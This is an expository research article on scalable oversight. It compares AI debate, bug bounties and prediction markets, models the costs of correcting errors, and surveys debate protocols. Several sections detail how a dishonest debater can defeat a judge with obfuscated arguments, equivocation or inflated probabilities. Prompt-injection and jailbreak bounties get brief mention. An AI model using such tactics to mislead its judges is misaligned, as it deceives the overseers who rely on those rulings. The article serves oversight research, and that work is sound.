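# When correcting errors costs too much in adversarial AI oversight

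## Oversight that pays someone to find errors

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when people lack the time or skill to check everything the systems produce. One family of proposed solutions offers a reward to whoever shows that an answer is wrong. Examples include debate between AI systems, bounties for reporting faults, and markets in which traders bet on whether an AI's answer will hold up. These schemes can only catch an error if somebody gains by correcting it, which depends on how much the search costs, who rules on the result, and how soon they rule.

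The shortage of checking is easiest to see in software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written code will overwhelm human oversight long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to follow. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written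 comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had also dropped by June 2026, to 36% of the early 2024 rate. Using AI reviewers has not clearly solved the problem. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up.

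The other reason is difficulty, which adding reviewers would not solve. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add that people may be unable to judge even a system's justification for its answer once the system outperforms them.

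### One faulty change under debate, bounties and markets

Suppose an AI system writes a large change to a company's software and reports that the change is correct. One function in the change relies on behaviour described in a library's documentation. The production servers run a different version of the library, so the function returns a wrong value there for certain inputs. The tests pass, and nobody at the company has time to read the whole change.

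This kind of oversight involves four parties. The author of the claim is the AI system that wrote the change and asserts that it works. The corrector is any person or AI system that could expose a fault in the change and would earn a reward for doing so. The judge decides whether an alleged fault is real, and may be a human, a weaker model or the reviewers of a bounty programme. The decision-maker chooses whether to ship the change. The judge and decision-maker are sometimes the same person, but it helps to treat the roles separately because a judge can rule correctly but too late, such as a week after the change has gone live.

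In debate, the corrector is a second AI system. Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to a pull request much like the one above. The reviewing agent asserts that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input, and the coding agent traces through the function to defend it. The reviewing agent narrows its attack to a single library call, the coding agent cites the documentation, and the reviewing agent answers that production runs another version. The judge then only has to look up the version number. Training rewards the winner, so over many such debates the coding agent should learn that faulty changes lose.

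A bounty is a payment offered to outsiders for reporting a valid fault. Under a bounty, a security researcher who notices the wrong value in the live product writes down the steps that reproduce it and sends them to the company, whose staff decide whether the report is valid and how much to pay for it. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026. It covers, for example, attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Such limits are common. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, notes that some AI bounty programmes admit researchers only by invitation or exclude important kinds of flaw. A company may therefore offer no payment for reporting a real error.

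In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to whether an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Suppose a contract pays 1 if the company confirms a fault in the change within ninety days, and it trades at 0.05. A trader who has spotted the library mismatch can buy it and stands to make 0.95 per contract. The buying pushes the price up, which warns the decision-maker without requiring them to follow the trader's reasoning. The trader is paid only at resolution, when the truth is settled, and that may come after the change has shipped. A variant called market making replaces the crowd with two models. One predicts what a human will end up believing, and the other is rewarded for producing arguments that shift the prediction.

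### The assumption they share

All of these schemes rest on the expectation that someone will expose any error that is known or could be found with reasonable effort, because exposing errors is rewarded. Irving and colleagues stated the version for debate as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and described it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

The best field evidence that people respond to being paid more to find errors comes from bug bounties. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the months before and after. The programme received three more bugs a month in that top tier, and bugs from reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Google programmes that hadn't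 changed their rewards showed no significant change. The researchers warn that an outside event could have contributed, and the evidence that the higher reward increased the total number of bugs is weaker.

Higher pay draws out more corrections, but not necessarily one for every findable error. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier AI company using debate protocols in production, so the evidence on debate comes from theory and experiment. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. Among other things, debaters must explore their best strategies in training rather than hold some back, human judgements must reward correct answers reliably enough, and no debater can be able to win with an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is known to be wrong somewhere but is built so that neither side can easily say where. In finance,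 too, errors have long persisted even when somebody knows about them. Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a price they know to be wrong.

### When a correction pays

A simple model combines these obstacles. A corrector looking for a flaw spends *c* (in time, computation or money) whether or not the search succeeds. The search finds the flaw with probability *f*. The corrector then brings a challenge, which the judge accepts in time with probability *p*. The corrector earns a reward *R* if the challenge is accepted and loses *L* if it is refused. This loss might be a forfeited stake, a damaged reputation or the hours spent documenting a rejected report.

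Once the flaw is in hand, then, a challenge is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The corrector has only the chance *f* of getting that far, so searching pays when

*f* [*pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*] > *c*

This is a way to compare schemes, not a published theorem. It assumes the corrector cares only about average gains and can estimate all five quantities. It leaves out the possibility that the corrector is mistaken about the flaw. The units can be dollars for a bounty hunter or points of reward for a model in training.

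Take a reward of 10,000, a loss of 5,000 and a one-in-five chance that the search succeeds.

| Chance that the judge accepts in time (*p*) | Average value of a challenge, flaw in hand | Most the corrector will spend on search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,500 | 1,700 |
| 0.7 | 5,500 | 1,100 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −2,000 | 0 |

A fall in *p* from 0.7 to 0.4 cuts the chance of acceptance by less than half, but it cuts the search budget by more than four-fifths. Below *p* = 1/3, the budget is zero. That threshold equals *L*/(*R* + *L*), which doesn't depend on *f* or *c*, so better search tools don't give a corrector who expects the judge to refuse any reason to search. The threshold also applies to a corrector who already knows about the fault. An engineer who found the library mismatch by accident, without spending anything, would still keep quiet at *p* = 0.2.

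The schemes set these quantities differently. In a zero-sum debate, a side that concedes loses the round anyway, so a failed challenge leaves it no worse off and *L* is close to zero. In a market, the price fixes both *R* and *L*. A trader who buys at 0.05 stands to gain 0.95 or lose 0.05, so the threshold is 0.05, equal to the price. The trader should therefore buy only when the chance of winning the bet exceeds the market's estimate by enough to make the investigation worthwhile.

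Correction can fail because it costs too much, which depends on *c* and *f*. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives clear figures for one search. An AI model was run about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, and the most serious flaw it found would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but all the runs together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. If that flaw had been the only one to find, a corrector paying about $20 per run for a one-in-a-thousand chance would have needed to expect a payout of nearly $20,000 for finding it to break even. The search also produced several dozen other findings, which spreads the cost. Where only the first finder collects, competition lowers *f* further,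 because *f* is then the chance of finding the flaw before anyone else does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions, and left any payment for partial successes to the company's discretion.

Search costs may also explain who responded to Google's higher rewards. The number of newcomers to the programme stayed roughly constant, but a small group of them was far more productive than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across bugs while using Google's products for other reasons, and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. Professionals have to choose where to spend months searching, so their *c* is large and a higher *R* can change where they search.

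A correction can also be too risky, when *p* is low or *L* is high. A corrector with a good argument may then not bring it, because the judge might fail to follow it. Raising the reward helps. At *p* = 0.4, doubling *R* to 20,000 lifts the search budget in the example from 200 to 1,000. Removing the penalty for refused challenges, with *R* left at 10,000, lifts it to 800, but also makes it cheaper to flood the judge with bad challenges. Judges already have many to reject, as in Google's programme, where most reports lead to no bug in any product.

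The remaining failure is a late ruling. Because *p* counts only acceptance in time, it falls as the deadline approaches, even with a competent judge and a sound argument. If the judge would eventually uphold the challenge to the faulty change with probability 0.8, and the ruling is certain to arrive before the release, the corrector in the example will spend up to 1,400 on the search. If the ruling has only an even chance of arriving in time, *p* drops to 0.4 and the corrector will spend at most 200.

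### Answers that nobody challenges

The decision-maker sees none of these quantities, only whether someone has challenged the change. If nobody has, the decision-maker cannot tell whether the change is correct, nobody checked it, somebody checked it and missed the error, or somebody found the error but decided that a challenge was not worth the trouble.

The schemes still have to draw conclusions from an absence of objections. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, the argument ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes it can change the judge's mind. *AI safety via market making*, the 2020 proposal for the two-model market, treats a prediction that has stopped moving as what the human would believe after hearing every relevant argument. In ordinary code review at the company that He and colleagues studied, humans continued to approve about half of all pull requests without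 a written comment while the total number of pull requests tripled. Such an approval may follow a careful reading or none at all. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but the researchers caution that many defects never lead to a reversal.

A long absence of reported flaws in heavily examined code can also be misleading. The OpenBSD flaw had been in the code for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, in a line that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

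An unchallenged change is more likely to be sound when correctors are more likely to challenge faults. Suppose one change in ten is faulty and nobody ever challenges a sound one. If correctors would challenge nine faults in ten, an unchallenged change has about a 1% chance of being faulty. If they would challenge one in five, the chance is about 8%. If searching is never worth their while, the chance stays at 10%, the same as with no reward. A decision-maker who does not know the correctors' costs cannot tell which figure applies.

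## Arguments whose flaw is too expensive to find

Checking a long argument from beginning to end takes a lot of work, and Irving and colleagues designed debate so that nobody would have to do it. The debater defending a claim splits it into smaller claims that together imply it. The critic picks one it says is false, the defender splits that one, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge directly. The ruling on that last claim decides the debate.

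One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a very large range. The defender states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The critic names a half with a wrong count, and the defender divides it again, until they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number. Each round halves the range, so a range of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds.

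Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters in this kind of game play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the number of steps the judge can take grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially many steps.

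The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The critic needs it because naming the wrong half of the range requires knowing how many primes each half contains. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes among numbers of up to *n* binary digits takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>30</sup> when *n* is 200. In terms of the earlier model, the theorem sets the search cost *c* to zero and the chance of success *f* to 1. Irving and colleagues listed the assumption of unlimited computing power among the gaps in their theory, along with the assumption that judges never make mistakes.

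### Debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe what happened when people played the game at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Debaters who understood the physics stood in for capable AI systems, and the judges knew less. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

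Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or replied with questions of their own. The team therefore made debaters set out separate claims and objections, take one disputed claim into each new round, and accept the ruling on the final round as the result of the whole debate.

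The new format made another trick easier to see. In a puzzle about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice together with its air, whose displacement does not. The debater could switch to whichever meaning defended the part of the argument under attack. To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy has no information about which part is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system, but for human debaters the team proposed bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point.

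*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described rules against several more tricks. A dishonest debater could keep a debate going forever by steering it back to the same question, so the rules now deducted a little from a debater's score for choosing the next topic. A debater could also make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the rules let opponents challenge the inference drawn from them. Debaters could also benefit from overstating probabilities. If the honest figure for a claim is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time. The team therefore stopped rewarding debaters for winning and instead scored the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

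### A false argument that neither side can pin down

These rules did not prevent one trick, which Barnes met while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that, without friction, the water had to travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

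A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the outcome to depend on one very small claim, because they doubted that judges could compare two large arguments in subjects they did not understand.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when its error lies in a few steps among too many to search. The defender doesn't know where the error is either. This makes the argument easy to produce, since nobody has to devise a subtle mistake and hide it.

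Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The defender picks any statement A that neither side can settle and that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, "if A, then F" counts as true whenever A is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and the critic has to guess which. The defender then splits the assertion under attack in a similar way, using another such statement. If the critic guessed wrong, everything from that point on is true and the critic has lost. If the critic guessed right, exactly one of the two new assertions is false, and the critic has to guess again. After seven rounds, the defender has used just seven of these statements, and the critic has reached one of 128 possible endpoints, only one of which is false.

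The version for physics is looser. The defender looks for a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and has roughly an even chance of being true if the defender's answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the defender either is arguing for something true or has a collection of substantial false claims that nobody has refuted.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is wrong, and neither side knows which. If the debate ends with the judge ruling on one randomly chosen step, the judge will find the error 1% of the time and rule for the defender the other 99%. Training on these rulings would reward the flawed argument almost as often as a sound one.

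A corrector who can keep checking will find the wrong step after about 50 checks on average. In the earlier table, finding the flaw was worth 8,500 to a corrector with a 0.9 chance of convincing the judge, so searching is worthwhile only if each check costs less than about 170. If the defender stretches the argument to 10,000 steps, each check has to cost less than 1.70. The defender chooses the length, so a defender who can add steps at little cost can make the search cost more than any fixed reward.

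Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when a random search for flaws would be good enough. A random search is good enough if the argument is small, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong. If 25 of an argument's 100 steps had to be wrong before the conclusion failed, checking ten steps at random would find at least one wrong step about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough.

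### Why the judge cannot credit the complaint

The honest side could truthfully tell the judge that an argument contains a flaw that would take too much work to find, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge accepts the complaint, every long argument loses, including the sound ones, but rejecting it lets obfuscated arguments win.

The critic's objection to each step can also be very small. A critic might grant each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If those chances are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, even though the two debaters differ by just one percentage point on each step. Barnes and Christiano saw something similar when they laid out honest physics arguments for comparison. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on an individual claim, and Barnes and Christiano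 thought this was probably too much to ask.

Spot checks raise a judge's confidence in a long argument very slowly. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a 100-step argument is sound or that it has one wrong step. Checking one random step and finding it correct lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 49.7%. After 50 correct steps the probability is still 33%, and after 90 it is 9%.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that would identify obfuscated arguments. Such arguments are long and don't follow the reasoning by which anyone actually reached the belief. However, an honest expert justifying an intuition to a layperson may also produce a long argument that doesn't match the original reasoning. A commenter on their post suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many physics problems and sensing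 that a certain approach will get messy, and such a feeling is hard to prove to a judge step by step.

There is little evidence that obfuscation works this generally. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, but Barnes said in a 2021 interview with Filan that the team had not shown this robustly by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that the approach would work, without systematically testing whether other experts could find the flaws. In their 2026 work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation arose naturally in these experiments and infer that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The pipe debate supports the claim that obfuscation arose naturally, but a few debates between people are weak evidence about what trained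 AI systems would do.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong without being able to show it

An honest debater who doesn't know the answer is in a different position. If neither system can tell whether a new alloy will last fifty years, the judge loses no knowledge when the critic fails to refute a claim about it. The remedy is to let debaters say they don't know. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, but they warned that debate becomes useless if this plea always succeeds. The 2019 team ran into a related limit with a question about slinkies. Videos showed clearly how the toy behaved, but the debaters could not find a convincing explanation. The team avoided such questions because it did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but cannot explain why it is true.

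With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano wanted debate to bring out everything a model knows, so they counted such arguments as a failure of the method, and they expected them to be common. Experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. A model may likewise rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training without retaining the cases that supported it.

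In the earlier model, a corrector whose search succeeds has found the flaw. In debate, a corrector who knows the answer is wrong must still point out the faulty step. A trader could bet against the same answer without finding the flaw, as long as something other than the argument eventually settles the bet.

### Primality and factoring

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the product of two very large secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but finding the two primes is far harder. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors other than itself, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but choosing the right one to attack is as hard as factoring the number. A debater who could always tell which side of X a factor was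 on could keep halving the range until only the factor was left.

The honest debater's own case consists of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can answer that this proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge has good reason to treat this complaint differently from the honest debater's similar one. The proof is fairly short, and a capable debater can usually tell whether a given lemma in it is true, so a critic's failure to name a false lemma is some evidence that there isn't one. The judge can't draw a similar conclusion when a critic fails to say which range contains a factor, because that task is too hard for any critic.

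Barnes and Christiano did not believe that the RSA example would defeat debate, because judges could learn to reject arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which had no such obvious feature for judges to recognize.

Commenters on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about later theoretical work, were more hopeful. One suggested that obfuscation may be possible only in circumstances that people can learn to recognise, because the defender has to spread the chance of error over many steps. Someone replied that more work produces a better answer on most tasks, so one could give the critic extra computing power and see whether the outcome changes. Factoring is unusual because the search yields nothing useful until it finds the factor.

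### Writing out the whole argument

Another commenter on the 2020 post proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. The reply was that this is close to how debate might run in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down. It reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which researchers believe is much smaller. MA is roughly the class of problems where one side can write a proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using some randomness.

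In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved what a scheme of this kind can achieve. The defender carries out the task and writes down every step, each small enough for a human to judge. The critic picks one step it claims is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and the defender wins if the step is correct.

The name refers to reduced work for both the debaters and the judge. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions humans must answer does not grow with *T*. In the 100-step example, the honest critic reads all 100 steps, predicts how a human would rule on each, and finds the wrong one. Each check takes little work because the step needs no further supporting argument. This raises the chance of finding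 the flaw from 1% to certainty, and the critic can calculate the work required in advance.

People do not always give the same answer, so the researchers extended the result to human judgments that vary at random. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which the defender must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The defender excludes one study and claims a three-in-four chance that a human would call it clearly flawed. If the critic disputes this, human raters examine the study. The defender wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

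This version works best when small errors in the human judgments have little effect on the final answer. A number *K* limits this effect. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>, so the method saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. Even if *K* stays at 1, so that the number of judgments doesn't grow, the published protocol calls for millions of them on the one disputed step. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and it does not cover questions that humans consistently get wrong.

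The main drawback is the length of the written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that, in the pull-request example, the coding system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. They call this "a significant sacrifice" because recursive debate lets the two sides go straight to the disputed library call. In a separate line of work on the same kind of task, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent in its protocols for a single AI system.

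For some tasks, the full argument may be too long to produce. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each a shortcut that humans can't evaluate, and justifying each shortcut takes 1,000 steps that humans can evaluate. The full argument then has a million steps. With recursion, the defender would write the 1,000 shortcuts, the critic would choose one, and the defender would expand only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps.

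But the critic again has to know which step to choose, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. In the factoring example in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the defender divides the possible factors into many ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the critic can only find them by searching the ranges one by one. With 1,000 ranges that each take 1,000 steps to search, the critic may need the same million steps that recursion was supposed to avoid.

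The post suggests that the critic multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the defender the same kind of question about the product. If the copy falsely claims to know that a range contains no factor, the critic can produce the factor and show that the defender's confidence is worthless. This works only if the critic can make up problems that it knows the solutions to and that the defender can't distinguish from the real one. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, where making up even one such problem is hard. Prover-estimator debate instead keeps the recursion but limits how much a defender's conclusion may depend on small errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) develops a protocol from it that does the same.

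## Debate rules that make refutation cheaper

A judge can rule correctly on a debate after reading very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits the judge has to read. If one debater writes out a computation of a million elementary steps and the other names a faulty one, the judge needs about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step, and three for its claimed output and two inputs. But this analysis, like the original debate theorem, doesn't count the work of finding the faulty step.

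Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, and the debate rules Li and colleagues published in October 2026 both try to reduce the work of finding a flaw. They demand more of the side making the claim, so that a critic can win without knowing where the flaw is.

### Betting on probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the prover defends an answer. The estimator plays the corrector's part, but only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. As Brown-Cohen and Irving explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a debate runs like this:

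1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is right.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims. The estimator gives a probability for each one, which may depend on whether the earlier ones hold.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim whose probability is supposedly wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2 until the claim is small enough for a human to judge directly.

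The prover earns most of its possible reward from mistakes in the estimator's probabilities. The probabilities for the sub-claims imply a probability for the claim above them, which may differ from the estimator's earlier figure. If the prover correctly predicted the direction of the difference, it gains in proportion to the gap, and if it predicted wrongly, it loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the implied probability. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with its answer. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

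The earlier argument has one wrong step in 100, which neither side can locate. Under the new rules, the estimator rates the conclusion as false and assigns each step a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent because an argument with exactly one wrong step in 100 must fail, even though any given step is 99% likely to be right.

The prover now has to bet against one of the 99% figures. Suppose it bets that the figure for some step is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is correct, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if the step is the flawed one. Its average gain is zero, and betting that the figure is too high does no better, so the estimator has defeated the argument without pointing to the flaw.

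Brown-Cohen and Irving compare such a prover to a programmer who submits all the logic for a task in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are.

A real prover may have some idea of which steps are weak, so guessing 99% for every step won't always be enough. The estimator needs probabilities that this particular prover can't tell apart from the truth. The proof shows that such probabilities exist and that producing them takes only moderately more computation than the prover uses. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, because the estimator must consider every combination of true and false. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations and twenty have about a million, so the protocol keeps each split small and uses more rounds.

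The proof constructs the estimator's strategy by repeatedly correcting it wherever the prover can beat it. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The proof therefore shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will find it.

The estimator must also have roughly the same knowledge as the prover. A commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar systems, and suggested letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context. A much stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator can't counter.

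### What the proofs guarantee

Completeness is the guarantee that a truthful prover earns at least a certain amount on average, whatever the estimator does. It holds if the prover answers correctly, can split the claim into sub-claims whose answers it knows, and has an argument that is not too fragile.

Soundness restricts what a prover can earn from wrong answers. For any prover, some estimator can limit its average reward to roughly that same minimum times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right on 90% of questions would earn about 90% as much as one that is always right, so training for reward should favour correct answers.

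To see how a truthful prover earns its minimum, suppose the estimator says that a true claim is false. When the prover splits the claim, the estimator can either give honest figures for the sub-claims, which contradict its first figure, or lie about at least one of them, in which case the prover challenges that sub-claim in the next round. Eventually the estimator switches to the truth or the judge rules, and the prover gains. The stakes grow every round so that this gain outweighs anything the prover lost earlier. If they triple, for instance, the first three rounds are worth at most 1, 3 and 9, or 13 in total, while the fourth is worth 27.

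### Why a true argument can still lose

The estimator can also spread a false claim over many steps, so that its estimate for each step is only slightly wrong. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument are correct and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator falsely says that exactly one step is wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being correct, just as it did with the flawed argument. The truthful prover can pick any step, say that the figure is too low, and be right every time. But it gains only 0.01, compared with an average of zero for the prover with the flawed argument, so it takes many debates to tell the two apart.

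Now suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 25 of the 100 steps are wrong. To deny it outright, the estimator must predict at least 25 wrong steps, so it must give at least one step a 75% or lower chance of being correct. A truthful prover picks that step and gains at least 0.25.

Sensitivity, written ρ, measures this difference. If each sub-claim's estimate is off by at most some small amount, the conclusion's estimate can be off by at most ρ times that amount. The argument that needs all 100 steps has ρ = 100, and the one that still holds with up to 24 errors has ρ = 4. An argument is stable if ρ is low. The guaranteed minimum for a truthful prover shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level of the debate, so fragile arguments produce a very weak training signal. If the stakes grow too slowly for the argument's sensitivity, an estimator can even gain by lying.

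The 2025 version of the theory defined stability too strictly, requiring the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in its sub-claims. The July 2026 revision corrected the definition to allow ρ to be 1 or more. ρ can't be less than 1 because an estimator can assign a 1% chance to all the supporting evidence failing together. If the evidence is sound, the estimates for every sub-claim and for the conclusion are each off by one percentage point, however much evidence there is.

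Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist wherever enough independent evidence supports each claim. If three independent pieces of evidence are each 90% likely to hold, a majority of them will hold about 97% of the time. If all three depend on the same assumption and fail together, the probability stays at 90%. Someone has to know whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can tell.

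This would be hard in the example of the faulty software change. The coding system might offer a passing test suite, a second implementation that gives the same outputs, and a check of the code against the documentation. If all three relied on the library version in the documentation, none of them would reveal that production runs a different one, even though they look like three separate reasons to trust the change.

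### Checking for fragility, then sampling

Li and colleagues do not use the probability estimates. Their defender splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The critic then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers and wins the debate immediately, or picks a sub-claim at random to pursue. The defender splits that sub-claim, and the process repeats until a human judges the last one.

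Their example is an AI agent that has completed a research project in quantitative social science. The agent's paper relies on a statistical assumption, which the parties agree to accept if most published papers in the field support it. Each sub-claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support the assumption. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic with no opinion about any of the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false claim. This corresponds to ρ = 4.

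If the defender says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority. A random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the critic would have to check all 50 papers to rule it out. Here ρ = 50, so if the limit on ρ is, say, 4, the defender loses for presenting such an argument, whether or not the majority is real.

For less regular arguments, the critic calculates ρ by giving each sub-claim a weight, such that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. The critic then picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights. If the conclusion is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on a false sub-claim.

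The weights matter when some evidence counts for more. Suppose the assumption depends on a particular data set being genuine as well as on majority support. The data set gets a weight of 1, because an error there is enough to overturn the conclusion, and each of the 66 papers gets 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so the critic picks the data set about 20% of the time, compared with 1.5% if it picked evenly among all 67 items.

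Li and colleagues point out that the critic only has to understand the argument's structure. In the original debate game, it had to know which sub-claim was false. A critic that knows which one is false can still choose it, because the guarantee for a truthful defender holds however the critic chooses.

### The cost over several levels

A false claim about a paper may rest on several more layers of argument. At each level, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error, so the chance of catching it over *d* levels is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is one in 64. If every claim splits into *q* = 99 sub-claims, searching the whole argument would require examining 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 sub-claims.

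A single debate has only a one in 64 chance of catching the lie, so the protocol runs many debates. The probability that the critic has caught the lie is about 63% after 64 runs and 99% after 293. In general, the number of runs needed is ρ<sup>*d*</sup> times a logarithmic factor that depends on how much certainty the decision-maker wants. The table omits this factor.

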